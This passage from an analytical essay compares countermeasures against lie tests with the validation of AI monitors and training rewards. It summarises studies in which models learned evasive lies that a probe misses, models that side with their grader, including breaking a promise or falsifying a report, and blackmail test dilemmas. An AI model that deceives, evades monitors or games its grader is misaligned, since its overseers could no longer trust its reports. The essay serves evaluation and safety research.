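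If a test withstands one attempt to beat it, that is weak evidence that it will withstand the next. In the first experiment, the resemblance method seemed less accurate but robust, because the countermeasure made no difference to it. In the second experiment, it lost almost two-thirds of its detections.

An examiner could have used reaction times as a warning that some people were using a countermeasure. In week 2 of the second experiment, most people took more than twice as long to respond to the irrelevant items as they had in week 1, and their times did not overlap with those from week 1. In the first experiment, countermeasure users were also slower on average, but the fastest of them responded as quickly as people who weren't using one, and these fastest users were the ones who beat the test.

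The most worrying result came in the third week, after the students had stopped using the countermeasure. They confirmed this in interviews, and their reaction times had returned to normal, yet 5 of the 12 still escaped detection, with brain responses like those of innocent people. Repetition doesn't seem to explain this, because a control group took the test three times without learning the countermeasure, and the test caught 9 of 10 of them in the last week. Rosenfeld's team did not know the mechanism. If the effect is real, someone could practise privately and then take the test without doing anything an examiner could notice.

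### Countermeasures in the scanner

Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) tried a similar countermeasure against fMRI in *Lying in the Scanner*. Participants saw their own date of birth among unfamiliar dates and concealed that they recognised it. The researchers detected deception in individual participants with 100 percent accuracy using activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, but accuracy fell to 33 percent when participants used the countermeasure.

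The tiny movements in that countermeasure left a trace, because planning a movement activates the motor cortex. *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested a purely mental one. Twenty people concealed a number while lying in the scanner. Average activity in seven brain regions separated people who knew the number from people who didn't with an accuracy index of 0.86 without the countermeasure and 0.71 with it. Average reaction times rose only from 538 to 554 milliseconds, a difference that could easily be chance, so reaction times would not have helped an examiner much.

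A whole-brain analysis showed no significant loss of accuracy, but it was less accurate to begin with, and a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate drop. Hsu and colleagues suggest only that this kind of analysis may be more robust.

Researchers have also used fMRI to tell whether a person recognises a face. Uncapher (2015) notes that some such studies had reached accuracies of 70 to 90 percent and that their vulnerability to countermeasures was a major open question. Uncapher's team then asked participants to direct their attention and memories in ways that disguised recognition. Accuracy fell to chance, according to Hsu and colleagues.

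All three experiments tested recognition, whereas the scans in *Semrau* compared lies with truthful answers. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* argues that trained people could defeat that comparison too, by making their brains work harder during the control questions. This argument is plausible because the method depends on a difference between two conditions, but it does not provide a measured error rate.

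### The Complex Trial Protocol

Rosenfeld's laboratory redesigned the P300 test in response to its own findings. In the original version, watching for the target drew attention away from the probe and reduced the response to it. The new version, the Complex Trial Protocol, separates the two tasks. The person first sees the probe or an irrelevant item and presses a button to acknowledge it. About a second later, a string of numbers appears, and the person decides whether it is the target.

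This makes the response to the probe larger and harder to hide. The old countermeasure can backfire, because a person who responds secretly to every irrelevant item makes the probe stand out as the only item without a secret response.

*The P300-Based, Complex Trial Protocol for Concealed Information Detection* (Labkovsky and Rosenfeld, 2011) tested the protocol on students who concealed their birthdays. Five groups of 12 used mental countermeasures against different numbers of items, from one to all five. The test caught 57 of these 60 students, along with all 13 guilty students who used no countermeasure. Slow responses also exposed 41 of the 60. The test wrongly flagged 1 of 13 innocent students, but with a sample this small, the true false positive rate could be above 30 percent.

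An earlier study from the same laboratory had a very different result. *Assigned Versus Random Countermeasure-Like Responses in the P300-Based Complex Trial Protocol* (Meixner, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2009) tested two versions of the acknowledgement task. When people pressed a button at random, the test caught 11 of 12 ordinary guilty participants but only 4 of 11 who used countermeasures. When they had to press an assigned button, it caught 8 of 15 ordinary guilty participants and 7 of 16 who used countermeasures. Meixner and colleagues blamed the extra mental work. But Labkovsky and Rosenfeld also used random button presses and caught 95 percent of countermeasure users, so extra work can't be the whole explanation. Two studies of such similar versions disagree too much to support the general claim that the Complex Trial Protocol resists countermeasures.

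*The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol* (Lukács, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) compared two scoring rules that Rosenfeld's laboratory had used. One compares the response to the probe with the responses to all the irrelevant items together, and the other compares it with the largest response to any single irrelevant item. In ordinary testing the two rules are about equally accurate, but the second produces slightly fewer false positives, so a laboratory choosing on that basis would probably prefer it.

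Sixty people took part, and 31 of them used countermeasures against two of the six irrelevant items. The first rule still worked, but the second was "severely vulnerable" because a person can defeat it by making just one irrelevant item produce a response as large as the probe's. This weakness matters most when investigators do not know the answer. To learn which of several cities terrorists plan to attack, for example, they have to look for the city with the largest response, and a countermeasure could lead them to the wrong one.

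Reaction times were less useful as a warning here too. The countermeasure users were no slower overall than the other participants, although they took about 44 milliseconds longer on the two items they had singled out than on the other four. People can also learn to control their reaction times. *Deception research today* describes an experiment in which a short training session and instructions to speed up deceptive answers made lies and truths indistinguishable by speed.

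Later authors don't always mention the weaker scoring rule. *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test* counts Lukács and colleagues' paper among the studies showing that the Complex Trial Protocol resists countermeasures, but their results support that claim under only one of the two rules.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can beat the test by suppressing memories. Afzali and colleagues describe two studies, by Bergström's group and Hu's group, in which guilty participants who tried to keep a mock crime out of mind were more likely to pass the Complex Trial Protocol. Rosenfeld replied that the studies had not ruled out other explanations, and found that suppression did not work for factual memories. It may still work for memories of events, which are what a criminal would want to hide.

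In *Countering Countermeasures*, Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014) redesigned the test in another way. They showed items so quickly that people could hardly perceive those they didn't already know, which left little time to do anything about them.

### A $100,000 prize and two mental strategies

Farwell rejects Rosenfeld's results because the tests did not follow his 20 standards. He also ran an experiment in which, according to Afzali and colleagues, he tested nine people who had knowledge of real crimes and offered them $100,000 if they could make the test classify them as not having it. He told them to use the same kinds of countermeasure as Rosenfeld's volunteers, and the test still correctly classified all nine as having the knowledge.

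The prize is a good answer to the complaint that laboratory volunteers have no reason to try hard. None of the nine people beat the test, but with so few people, the true share who could might still be as high as 28 percent. Trained spies also differ from volunteers in more than motivation.

The New Zealand team that independently tested brain fingerprinting also tested countermeasures in its 2023 study. Sixteen students who had already taken the test on an event from their own lives took it again, eight while trying to keep the event out of mind and eight while trying to think about a different event. Neither strategy worked. The team again followed Farwell's standards, so the result applies to his method. But with only eight people per strategy, even a perfect detection record would be compatible with 31 percent of people beating the test. The team left the covert responses from Rosenfeld's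 2004 study, which had been the most effective countermeasure against the older test, for later experiments.

### How to state a robustness claim

These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different people, strategies and scoring rules. A claim that a test is "resistant to countermeasures" leaves out those details. A more informative claim about Labkovsky and Rosenfeld's experiment would be that the test caught 57 of 60 psychology students who learned a mental strategy shortly before taking it, that slow responses revealed 41 of them, and that the test wrongly flagged 1 of 13 innocent students at the same threshold.

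The students used a strategy that the researchers chose, but a real opponent would look for the best one available. The students also had no chance to practise for weeks while watching their own brain waves.

If a lab averages its results across strategies, it can overstate how well a monitor detects people who choose their strategy to avoid detection. Suppose a monitor detects 95 percent of attempts that use one strategy, 95 percent that use another, and 40 percent that use a third. The average is 77 percent, but people who know about all three will choose the third, and the monitor will detect only 40 percent of their attempts.

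AI judges and monitors also lose accuracy when someone chooses inputs to mislead them. A lab that relies on a judge or monitor where people have a reason to cheat therefore needs to measure how accurate the system is when skilled people are trying to mislead it.

A lab also has to report what happens after a failed attempt, because an AI system's users can often try again. If a monitor misses 5 percent of attempts and the errors are independent, a person who can try 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the lab blocks that person after the first attempt it detects, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The monitor's effectiveness therefore depends on whether the lab blocks the people it catches and how easily they can return under another name.

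### Secrecy and independent checking

A lab could try to protect a signal by keeping its workings secret. This is reasonable up to a point, because a person who doesn't know what a test measures will find it harder to change the result. Publishing a working countermeasure may also help people who would never have found it themselves.

The concealed information test also depends on secrecy, but only about a few details of each crime. The police can replace a detail that leaks, and researchers can still publish and test the method. A secret method is much harder to replace after a leak. Advice on how to beat the polygraph was already easy to find when the National Research Council wrote its review.

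Secrecy also makes the evidence worse. The National Research Council accepted that some research on countermeasures would have to be classified, but expected it to be less reliable because other scientists could not review it, share the data or publish a rebuttal. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* argues that the algorithms for analysing scans involve subjective choices, which outsiders should be able to examine. Because Rosenfeld's laboratory had published its scoring rules for the Complex Trial Protocol, researchers in Hungary could find out that one of them was easy to defeat.

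Agencies may have another motive for keeping a test's weaknesses quiet. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening could deter people from breaking security rules and lead others to confess, but only because they believe it works. Publishing its failures might weaken these effects. But officials may come to believe in the test too, and relax other security measures that work better.

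A lab can keep a monitor's exact threshold and the inputs that defeat it confidential and still allow independent checks, by giving outside testers full access and letting them publish the error rates. The testers should attack the monitor twice, first with only the knowledge an ordinary user has and then with everything the lab knows. If the monitor detects 90 percent of the first set of attempts and 50 percent of the second, 40 percentage points of its detection rate depend on secrecy. The lab can then decide whether it could tolerate that drop if the details leaked.

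Keeping a signal secret does not protect it when a lab uses it as a training reward, because training can reinforce behavior that raises the score even if the model has no information about how the signal works.

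## What happens when a signal is used as a training reward

An error rate describes how a signal performs on a particular set of outputs. If a lab uses the signal only to evaluate a model, the outputs stay much the same, and so does the error rate. Training on the signal makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those that score well only because the signal misjudges them. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of monitors that look for cheating by coding models, describes a feedback loop in which training changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect.

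An error too rare to matter in evaluation can become common in training. Suppose an LLM judge gives absurdly high marks to 1 answer in 10,000, perhaps because it contains an odd phrase. A lab that checks 1,000 of the judge's verdicts has only about a 10 percent chance of finding such a mistake, and would reasonably call the judge accurate. A training run with 150,000 answers will contain about 15 such mistakes. Each undeserved high mark makes the model a little more likely to use the phrase again, which earns more high marks, and eventually the phrase may appear in most of what the model writes.

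### Goodhart's law

The general principle is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, lists four mechanisms behind it, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant:

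- Regressional: the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will pass over better players who are shorter.
- Extremal: the correlation holds over an ordinary range, and strong optimisation pushes beyond that range.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together for some other reason, so raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but a model that learns to write longer answers does not thereby become more informative.
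- Adversarial: the model actively manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect to see this in its own experiments, because its models were too weak, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable ones.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed, and in particular on how common very large gaps are. The judge with the odd phrase is dangerous because its errors are rare but huge. A judge that often made small errors might be a safer reward, even with a higher error rate.

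### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats had an unusually high risk of sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Many doctors concluded that the drugs would save lives and wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, according to the US National Institutes of Health article *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Many also thought a trial would be unethical because they considered it obvious that the drugs worked.

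*Preliminary report* (1989) describes the trial the sceptics had wanted. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra heartbeats subsided. They did in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients, and those patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. The comparison therefore included only patients whose proxy the drugs could improve. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped the part of the trial testing those two drugs.

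Nobody here was trying to beat a test. The extra beats did predict which survivors were at risk, so a doctor could have used them to decide whom to watch more closely. But the earlier research hadn't shown that suppressing the beats would lower the risk. For some medical proxies, changing the proxy does improve the outcome. NIH points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes, heart attacks or early deaths. Doctors can learn this only from trials that count those outcomes. Similarly, an AI lab would have to train a model on the signal and then measure the outcome the lab wanted.

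### Training against a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. Cundy and Gleave imagined a company with two sorts of human grader. Cheap graders prefer a pleasant lie to an unwelcome truth unless something alerts them, while expensive graders recognise lies. To save money, the company uses a lie detector to choose which answers the expensive graders review. Cundy and Gleave simulated the graders with a fixed rule.

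1. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with some background information, a question, an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has accidentally recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing has, and that usage is up 12 percent.
2. They trained a lie detector on 5 percent of the examples. It was a simple activation probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.
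3. They set aside another 5 percent for the final test and applied the grading rule to the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The rule turned these values into choices between the two answers, with some randomness, so that an undetected lie beat the truth about 73 percent of the time.
4. They trained the model on these choices and had GPT-4o judge how many of its answers to new questions were deceptive.

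The model never interacted with the detector during training. The detector affected only the choices in step 3, yet some of the trained models learned to evade it almost perfectly.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, here eight. A reward model that has learned from the graders' choices scores them, and training favours the answers that did better than the others in the group. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the existing pairs of answers and writes nothing of its own. When the detector caught less than roughly 70 percent of lies, GRPO produced models that deceived in over 85 percent of their answers. DPO kept the figure under 25 percent at realistic detection rates. Three of the trained models, which Cundy and Gleave examined on 100 questions each, show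 the contrast:

| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used in grading | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before any of this training, the original Llama model gave deceptive answers to 22 percent of the questions. A DPO model with a rate just under 25 percent is therefore no more honest than the original, though it is far more honest than the GRPO models that learned to lie.

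Exploration probably accounts for much of the difference between the methods. A GRPO model samples many wordings and learns which ones earn high rewards. A DPO model is trained on one lie per question, so it can learn that graders often prefer lies but has little opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses.

It also matters how far training lets the model move from its starting point. GRPO subtracts a penalty from the reward,

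return = reward − β · KL,

where KL measures how much the model's probabilities for its answers have drifted from those of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a large β brought deception down towards zero. With β below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies. At the smallest value, every answer followed a template that began with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". With a detector that caught about 90 percent of lies, β mattered much less.

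Labs may not be able to rely on this penalty, because it also limits useful changes. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models now use ever smaller values of β, and they doubt that the values in their own experiment would be practical for the largest models.

### The lies that the detector misses

Detector accuracy is the remaining factor, and a simple calculation makes the problem look easier than it is. Suppose the detector catches a share *p* of lies. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, their formula for the average reward of a lie comes to

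−1 · *p* + 2 · (1 − *p*) = 2 − 3*p*.

A truthful answer always earns a reward of 1, so honesty has the higher expected reward whenever the detection rate *p* is above one third. At a detection rate of 80 percent, a lie earns −0.4 on average. The GRPO model trained with the detector that caught 57 percent of lies still lied 93 percent of the time, even though a lie would earn only 0.29 on average with that detector.

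As Cundy and Gleave say, the formula applies to a model that can't fool the detector. But a model in training can settle on the lies the detector catches least often. In a hypothetical case, four in five lies are blunt and the rest are evasive, and the detector catches 95 percent of the blunt lies and 20 percent of the evasive ones.

| Kind of answer | Share of lies before training | Detection rate | Average reward |
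|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | – | – | 1 |
| Blunt lie | 80% | 95% | −0.85 |
| Evasive lie | 20% | 20% | 1.4 |
| All lies | 100% | 80% | −0.4 |

Lying earns less reward than telling the truth on average, but evasive lying earns more. Training can therefore lead the model to tell only evasive lies, and the share of lies the detector catches then falls from 80 to 20 percent. To predict whether training will favor honesty, a lab would need to know the detection rate for the most evasive kind of lie the model is likely to find.

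In this example, raising the penalty for a detected lie from 1 to more than 3 removes the advantage of evasive lying. But no penalty is large enough to deter a kind of lie that the detector never catches.

In one of Cundy and Gleave's tests, an AI guide in a virtual museum knows that a company's environmental achievement is fabricated, and a visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified it. The detector assigned a plain "yes" a probability of more than 0.9999 of being a lie, but assigned only 0.0006 to a GRPO-trained model's answer that the exhibit relied on public reports and that no independent verification was necessary. Cundy and Gleave also wrote a lie by hand using words common in the honest answers, such as "unfortunately", and it scored 0.07. The detector evidently responded partly to wording, as did many of the probes that other researchers have tested for confounds.

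Random errors would be much less of a problem, because the model would have no pattern to learn. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) simulated monitors with accuracies of 90, 70 and 50 percent by flipping correct labels at random, and also trained models against real probes and LLM judges. A simulated monitor and a real one could both be 90 percent accurate and have very different effects on a model, so a lab should be cautious about setting an accuracy requirement from simulations alone.

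Although lies that evade the detector earn high reward, training with the most accurate detectors produced mostly honest models. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the small number of undetected lies in the training data, which gave the reward model too few examples to learn what those lies had in common. This protection weakened when they used GRPO with a reward model that learned more efficiently, and keeping the trained model honest then required a more accurate detector. In that setup, deception was about 25 percent at a detection rate of 88 percent and about 90 percent at a detection rate of 70 percent.

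Larger models may learn from fewer examples, but probes also work better on them. The detector's accuracy index rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger at the scale of current models. The recommendation that detectors catch more than 90 percent of lies is a reasonable minimum for the small models in the study, but there is no good reason to treat that level as safe for other models.

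The deception rates are themselves proxy measurements, because GPT-4o judged the answers. It agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time. If it was equally accurate on honest and deceptive answers, the standard correction for an imperfect judge changes 85 percent to about 93 and 25 percent to about 20, so the gap between the methods remains large. Low rates are less reliable. With such a judge, a perfectly honest model would get a measured deception rate of 9 percent, about the same as the best GRPO model. The judge may also be less accurate on the answers that matter most. One trained model admitted that nobody had verified the museum's claims but still presented them as the company's real goals, and Cundy and Gleave classed this answer as a partial truth.

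### Rewarding factual accuracy with probes

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Goodfire, reports a more encouraging experiment, which used probe readings as the reward for correcting false claims (hallucinations). Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first checked the claims in long answers by a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. The team then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts at a fraction of the cost.

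During training, one probe located each factual claim in an answer, and another estimated whether it was false. If the claim looked false, Gemma had to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a response accordingly. Separate probes for retractions and corrections scored the response. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings of whether the response was legible and on topic, so that meaningless text that scored well on the probe would earn little. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The team estimated that computing them with Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

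The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent, but most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Prasad and colleagues attribute 35 percentage points to these insertions, 13 to the trained model's corrections of claims, and 10 to the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Without the insertions, the reduction was 31 percent. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the monitoring and insertions. The 58 percent reduction also depended on generating 32 responses to each suspect claim and using the probes to pick the best.

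The team looked for several ways in which the model might have gamed the reward:

- It could have made fewer claims. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer and the original 63.6, although the figure fell to 59.1 with corrections inserted.
- It could have lost other abilities. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.
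- Its answers could have become worse in some way that nobody had thought to measure. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9 percent of the time, which is no different from chance.
- It could have changed its activations to suit the probes. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, which processed the trained model's text. After training, the probes selected equally good corrections whether they read the original model or the trained one.

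These checks are sensible but share a weakness, because the final evaluation used the same prompts and tools that the team used to label the training data. If Gemini labels certain false claims as true, the probes will have learned to do the same, and the evaluation will count those claims as true. The team audited the labels by hand, which reduces this risk. They also acknowledge that a model might learn to evade the probes with more training than the 360 steps they used.

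Incentives seem a likelier explanation than the frozen copy for why Goodfire's experiment went better than Cundy and Gleave's. Cundy and Gleave's graders scored an undetected lie twice as high as the truth. In Goodfire's experiment, nothing favoured false corrections except the probes' mistakes, so the model had less to gain from finding those mistakes. The frozen copy probably doesn't explain the difference, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and their models beat it by changing their words. Freezing the copy stops a model from disguising its own activations, but the probe still has to classify whatever text the model writes.

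### Models that side with their grader

A model can also score well because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what the model believed about its grader.

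The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other copy, these preferences were swapped. The researchers gave the grader and leadership opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that everyone else likes it too. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

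Each copy was then given a coding task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The team ran the experiment on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
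|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise 91 percent of the time, more often than either early version, but the other column shows how much this depended on its belief about the grader. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators. In 14 coding tests, the team used harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. The late version again sided with the grader more on average, though the increase was unclear in some tests.

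Training that rewards cheating seems to make models' behaviour depend more on their beliefs about the grader. In a test of coding style, Højmark and colleagues found that these beliefs shifted the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

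To validate the method, the team trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party for two of the models in all four tests. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the tests. The team thinks the fault lay in that model's training, not in the measurement. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but it has some support, because the lean shrank as they gave the model more varied training.

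Reward-seeking is a problem for any signal a lab uses as a reward, even an accurate one. If the lab finds a fault and trains against it, the model may learn only that the grader penalises that fault in that kind of situation. A separate test may not reveal this if the model can guess what the test rewards. In some of the transcripts, models recognised that the conflict between grader and user was a test and chose the user's preference for that reason.

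### Training on cases that resemble the test

A test can lose its value even if nobody uses its score as a reward. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. The company had a set of fictional dilemmas in which a model could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The obvious way to correct such behaviour was to generate many similar dilemmas and train the model on examples of good behaviour in them.

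In experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, training on about 10,000 such examples reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1 percent. This training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, although the test results alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

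Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice produced a better result. These conversations differ considerably from the test, in which the AI itself has to act. With one twenty-eighth as much data, they improved the test score as much as the larger set of dilemmas similar to the test had, and the model also did better in an older version of the audit. Models with practically the same test score therefore behaved differently elsewhere. The score was good evidence of general improvement only when the training data did not resemble the test cases.

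### What admission to training requires

A lab can use a signal for evaluation if it is accurate enough on the outputs the lab expects to see. To use it for training, the lab also needs evidence that the signal is accurate on the outputs training will produce, and the only direct way to get that evidence is a trial run. Researchers would train a model on the signal, pausing at several points to measure the real goal by some other means. If the signal keeps rising while the other measure stalls or falls, the lab should stop using the signal as a reward.

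Such a trial needs more than a handful of spot checks, but it doesn't have to be enormous. Suppose careful human graders can tell whether an answer is deceptive. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in deception from 5 to 10 percent, at the usual significance level, they would need to grade about 435 answers from each of the two versions of the model. They should also recalculate the signal's error rates on these answers, as after any other change to the model.

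The trial also needs comparison models. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compares models trained with real monitors to the model before training, a model trained without any monitor, one trained in an environment where cheating is impossible, and one whose monitor has the correct answers. If the model whose monitor is always right also behaves badly, a better probe won't solve the problem. If only the models with real monitors behave badly, researchers can look for the monitor errors that the models learned to exploit.

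The measure that the lab keeps out of training should be unlikely to share the reward's mistakes. A second probe trained on the same labels will tend to make the same mistakes, as will the LLM that supplied the labels. In the heart trial, the investigators counted deaths, which did not depend on a theory about extra heartbeats. AI labs will often have no measure that clear, but they can use questions with known answers, human investigation of a random sample, or situations unlike any in the training data. Cundy and Gleave also recommend a held-out monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the monitor used in grading.

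Even a held-out measure becomes less reliable if a lab keeps using it to choose between models. If a lab trains 20 equally honest versions of a model and picks the one with the best held-out score, that score will on average be almost two standard errors better than the model's true score, by luck alone. A lab that uses one held-out measure to choose between versions therefore needs another for the final check, which it uses as rarely as possible.

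The decision to admit a signal as a training reward should also specify how the lab may use it. Cundy and Gleave's results depended heavily on the training method and on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a success with DPO is weak evidence about GRPO. Similarly, Goodfire's results from 360 training steps are not evidence of what would happen over 36,000. The lab needs a new trial if it changes the method, weakens the penalty or trains for much longer.

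A reward-seeking model might still do well on all these checks by guessing what each one rewards. Labs can test for this by changing the model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and seeing whether its honesty changes with them. This can take a lot of training, since their study of coding style alone used 36 separately trained copies of each version of o3. The promise-breaking test needed only two copies of each version, so a lab could repeat a similar test during a long training run.

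## Whether AI labs should adopt a courtroom-style standard

Training trials take time and money, and a lab that demanded as much evidence for every use would rely on very few signals. US courts nevertheless come close to such a rule. Whoever offers a new technique has to show that it is reliable, and until then the jury doesn't hear about it. The argument for holding AI labs to the same rule goes like this:

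1. A lab can't check every verdict that a signal gives, because avoiding that work is the point of having the signal.
2. The people who develop a signal tend to overstate its accuracy.
3. People give a score more weight than it deserves, so they won't correct for the overstatement.
4. A lab should therefore keep a new signal out of its decisions until its developers have shown its error rates, independent groups have replicated the results, and the signal has withstood people who try to beat it.

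The argument holds only if developers exaggerate accuracy and users trust the reported figures. If developers reported accuracy correctly, or if users discounted the exaggeration, there would be little harm.

### Checking samples and testing one's own work

A lab can check much more than a court can. A jury hears about a test once and often never learns whether it was right. A lab can have people grade 500 of a model judge's verdicts every week, which would measure an error rate of 10 percent to within about 3 points, and stop using the judge if it gets worse. This works for common errors, but not for attacks that occur once in 10,000 conversations or deception that the human graders can't recognise either. For signals aimed at those, the argument for a courtroom-style standard mostly holds.

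Courts also have an opposing party, which a lab may lack. Steven Laken admitted the weaknesses of his brain scans because a prosecutor cross-examined him. A team that builds a probe may instead present it to colleagues who want to use it and have a deadline to meet.

The history of lie tests is good evidence that developers overstate accuracy, and so are the probes that did worse when other researchers tested them. But the incentives differ somewhat. Laken's company sold its test to other people, while a lab that builds a monitor for itself suffers from some of the monitor's mistakes, though not all, since the victim of a missed cyberattack is usually somebody else. The National Research Council recommended that an organisation with no responsibility for detecting lies and no commitment to any technique run a substantial part of the US government's research on the subject. A lab could similarly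 give validation to a team that neither built the signal nor needs it for a product.

### Whether people trust scores too much

The evidence for this claim is weaker. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) describes how early research on brain images supported it but later results were less clear. In an early study, people read good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and adding irrelevant information about the brain made the bad ones more satisfying. Another team found that people thought an article's reasoning made more sense when the article included a brain image than when it included a bar chart or no picture.

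Three later groups found no such effect of brain images, although studies with much larger samples replicated the effect of irrelevant neuroscience described in words. Aono and colleagues found that brain evidence made mock jurors more lenient in some decisions, including those about the death penalty. Brain evidence with images was not especially more persuasive than brain evidence without them.

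That review left out lie detection, where at least one experiment did find an effect. McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011), in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision-Making*, had 330 people read a summary of a criminal trial. Readers convicted more often when an fMRI scan indicated that the defendant was lying than when a polygraph or a thermal image of the face did, or when there was no lie test. But when the summary included a cross-examination that questioned the scan's validity, convictions fell to the level without any lie test. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* cites this work as a reason to expect that scans will sway jurors if nobody challenges them. The drop in convictions after cross-examination suggests that a good challenge can do much of what excluding the evidence would do.

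Automated scores can also influence people who have no reason to trust them. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers in an online experiment to mark the same student paper. Each teacher also saw a report from a fictitious AI detector, which put the AI-written share at either 7 or 87 percent. Teachers who saw the higher figure gave the paper lower marks for quality, originality, language and logical structure.

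A teacher who thinks a machine wrote the paper might understandably give it a lower mark for originality, but its logical structure is the same whoever wrote it. The detector didn't exist, so nobody could have known how often it was right, and only 16 of the teachers had used such a tool. Du and colleagues tested only one paper and two extreme scores, so the experiment doesn't show how teachers would react to a score of 40 percent or to a tool they had seen make mistakes.

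In other settings people trust algorithms too little. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* summarises research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even though it forecast better than humans did. In other studies people gave algorithmic advice a lot of weight, particularly when they weren't experts. When people see the advice may matter too. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less likely to follow bad advice if they had made their own judgment first.

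People don't always overtrust scores, and when they do, a lab can often reduce the problem by publishing error rates, inviting criticism and having reviewers judge a case before they see its score. But these remedies only work when a person reads the score. Software that blocks every request above a threshold will do so even when the score is doubtful, and a training algorithm optimizes the reward whether or not it is accurate. The argument for excluding a signal is therefore strongest when the signal takes effect without human review.

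### Reasons that belong to trials

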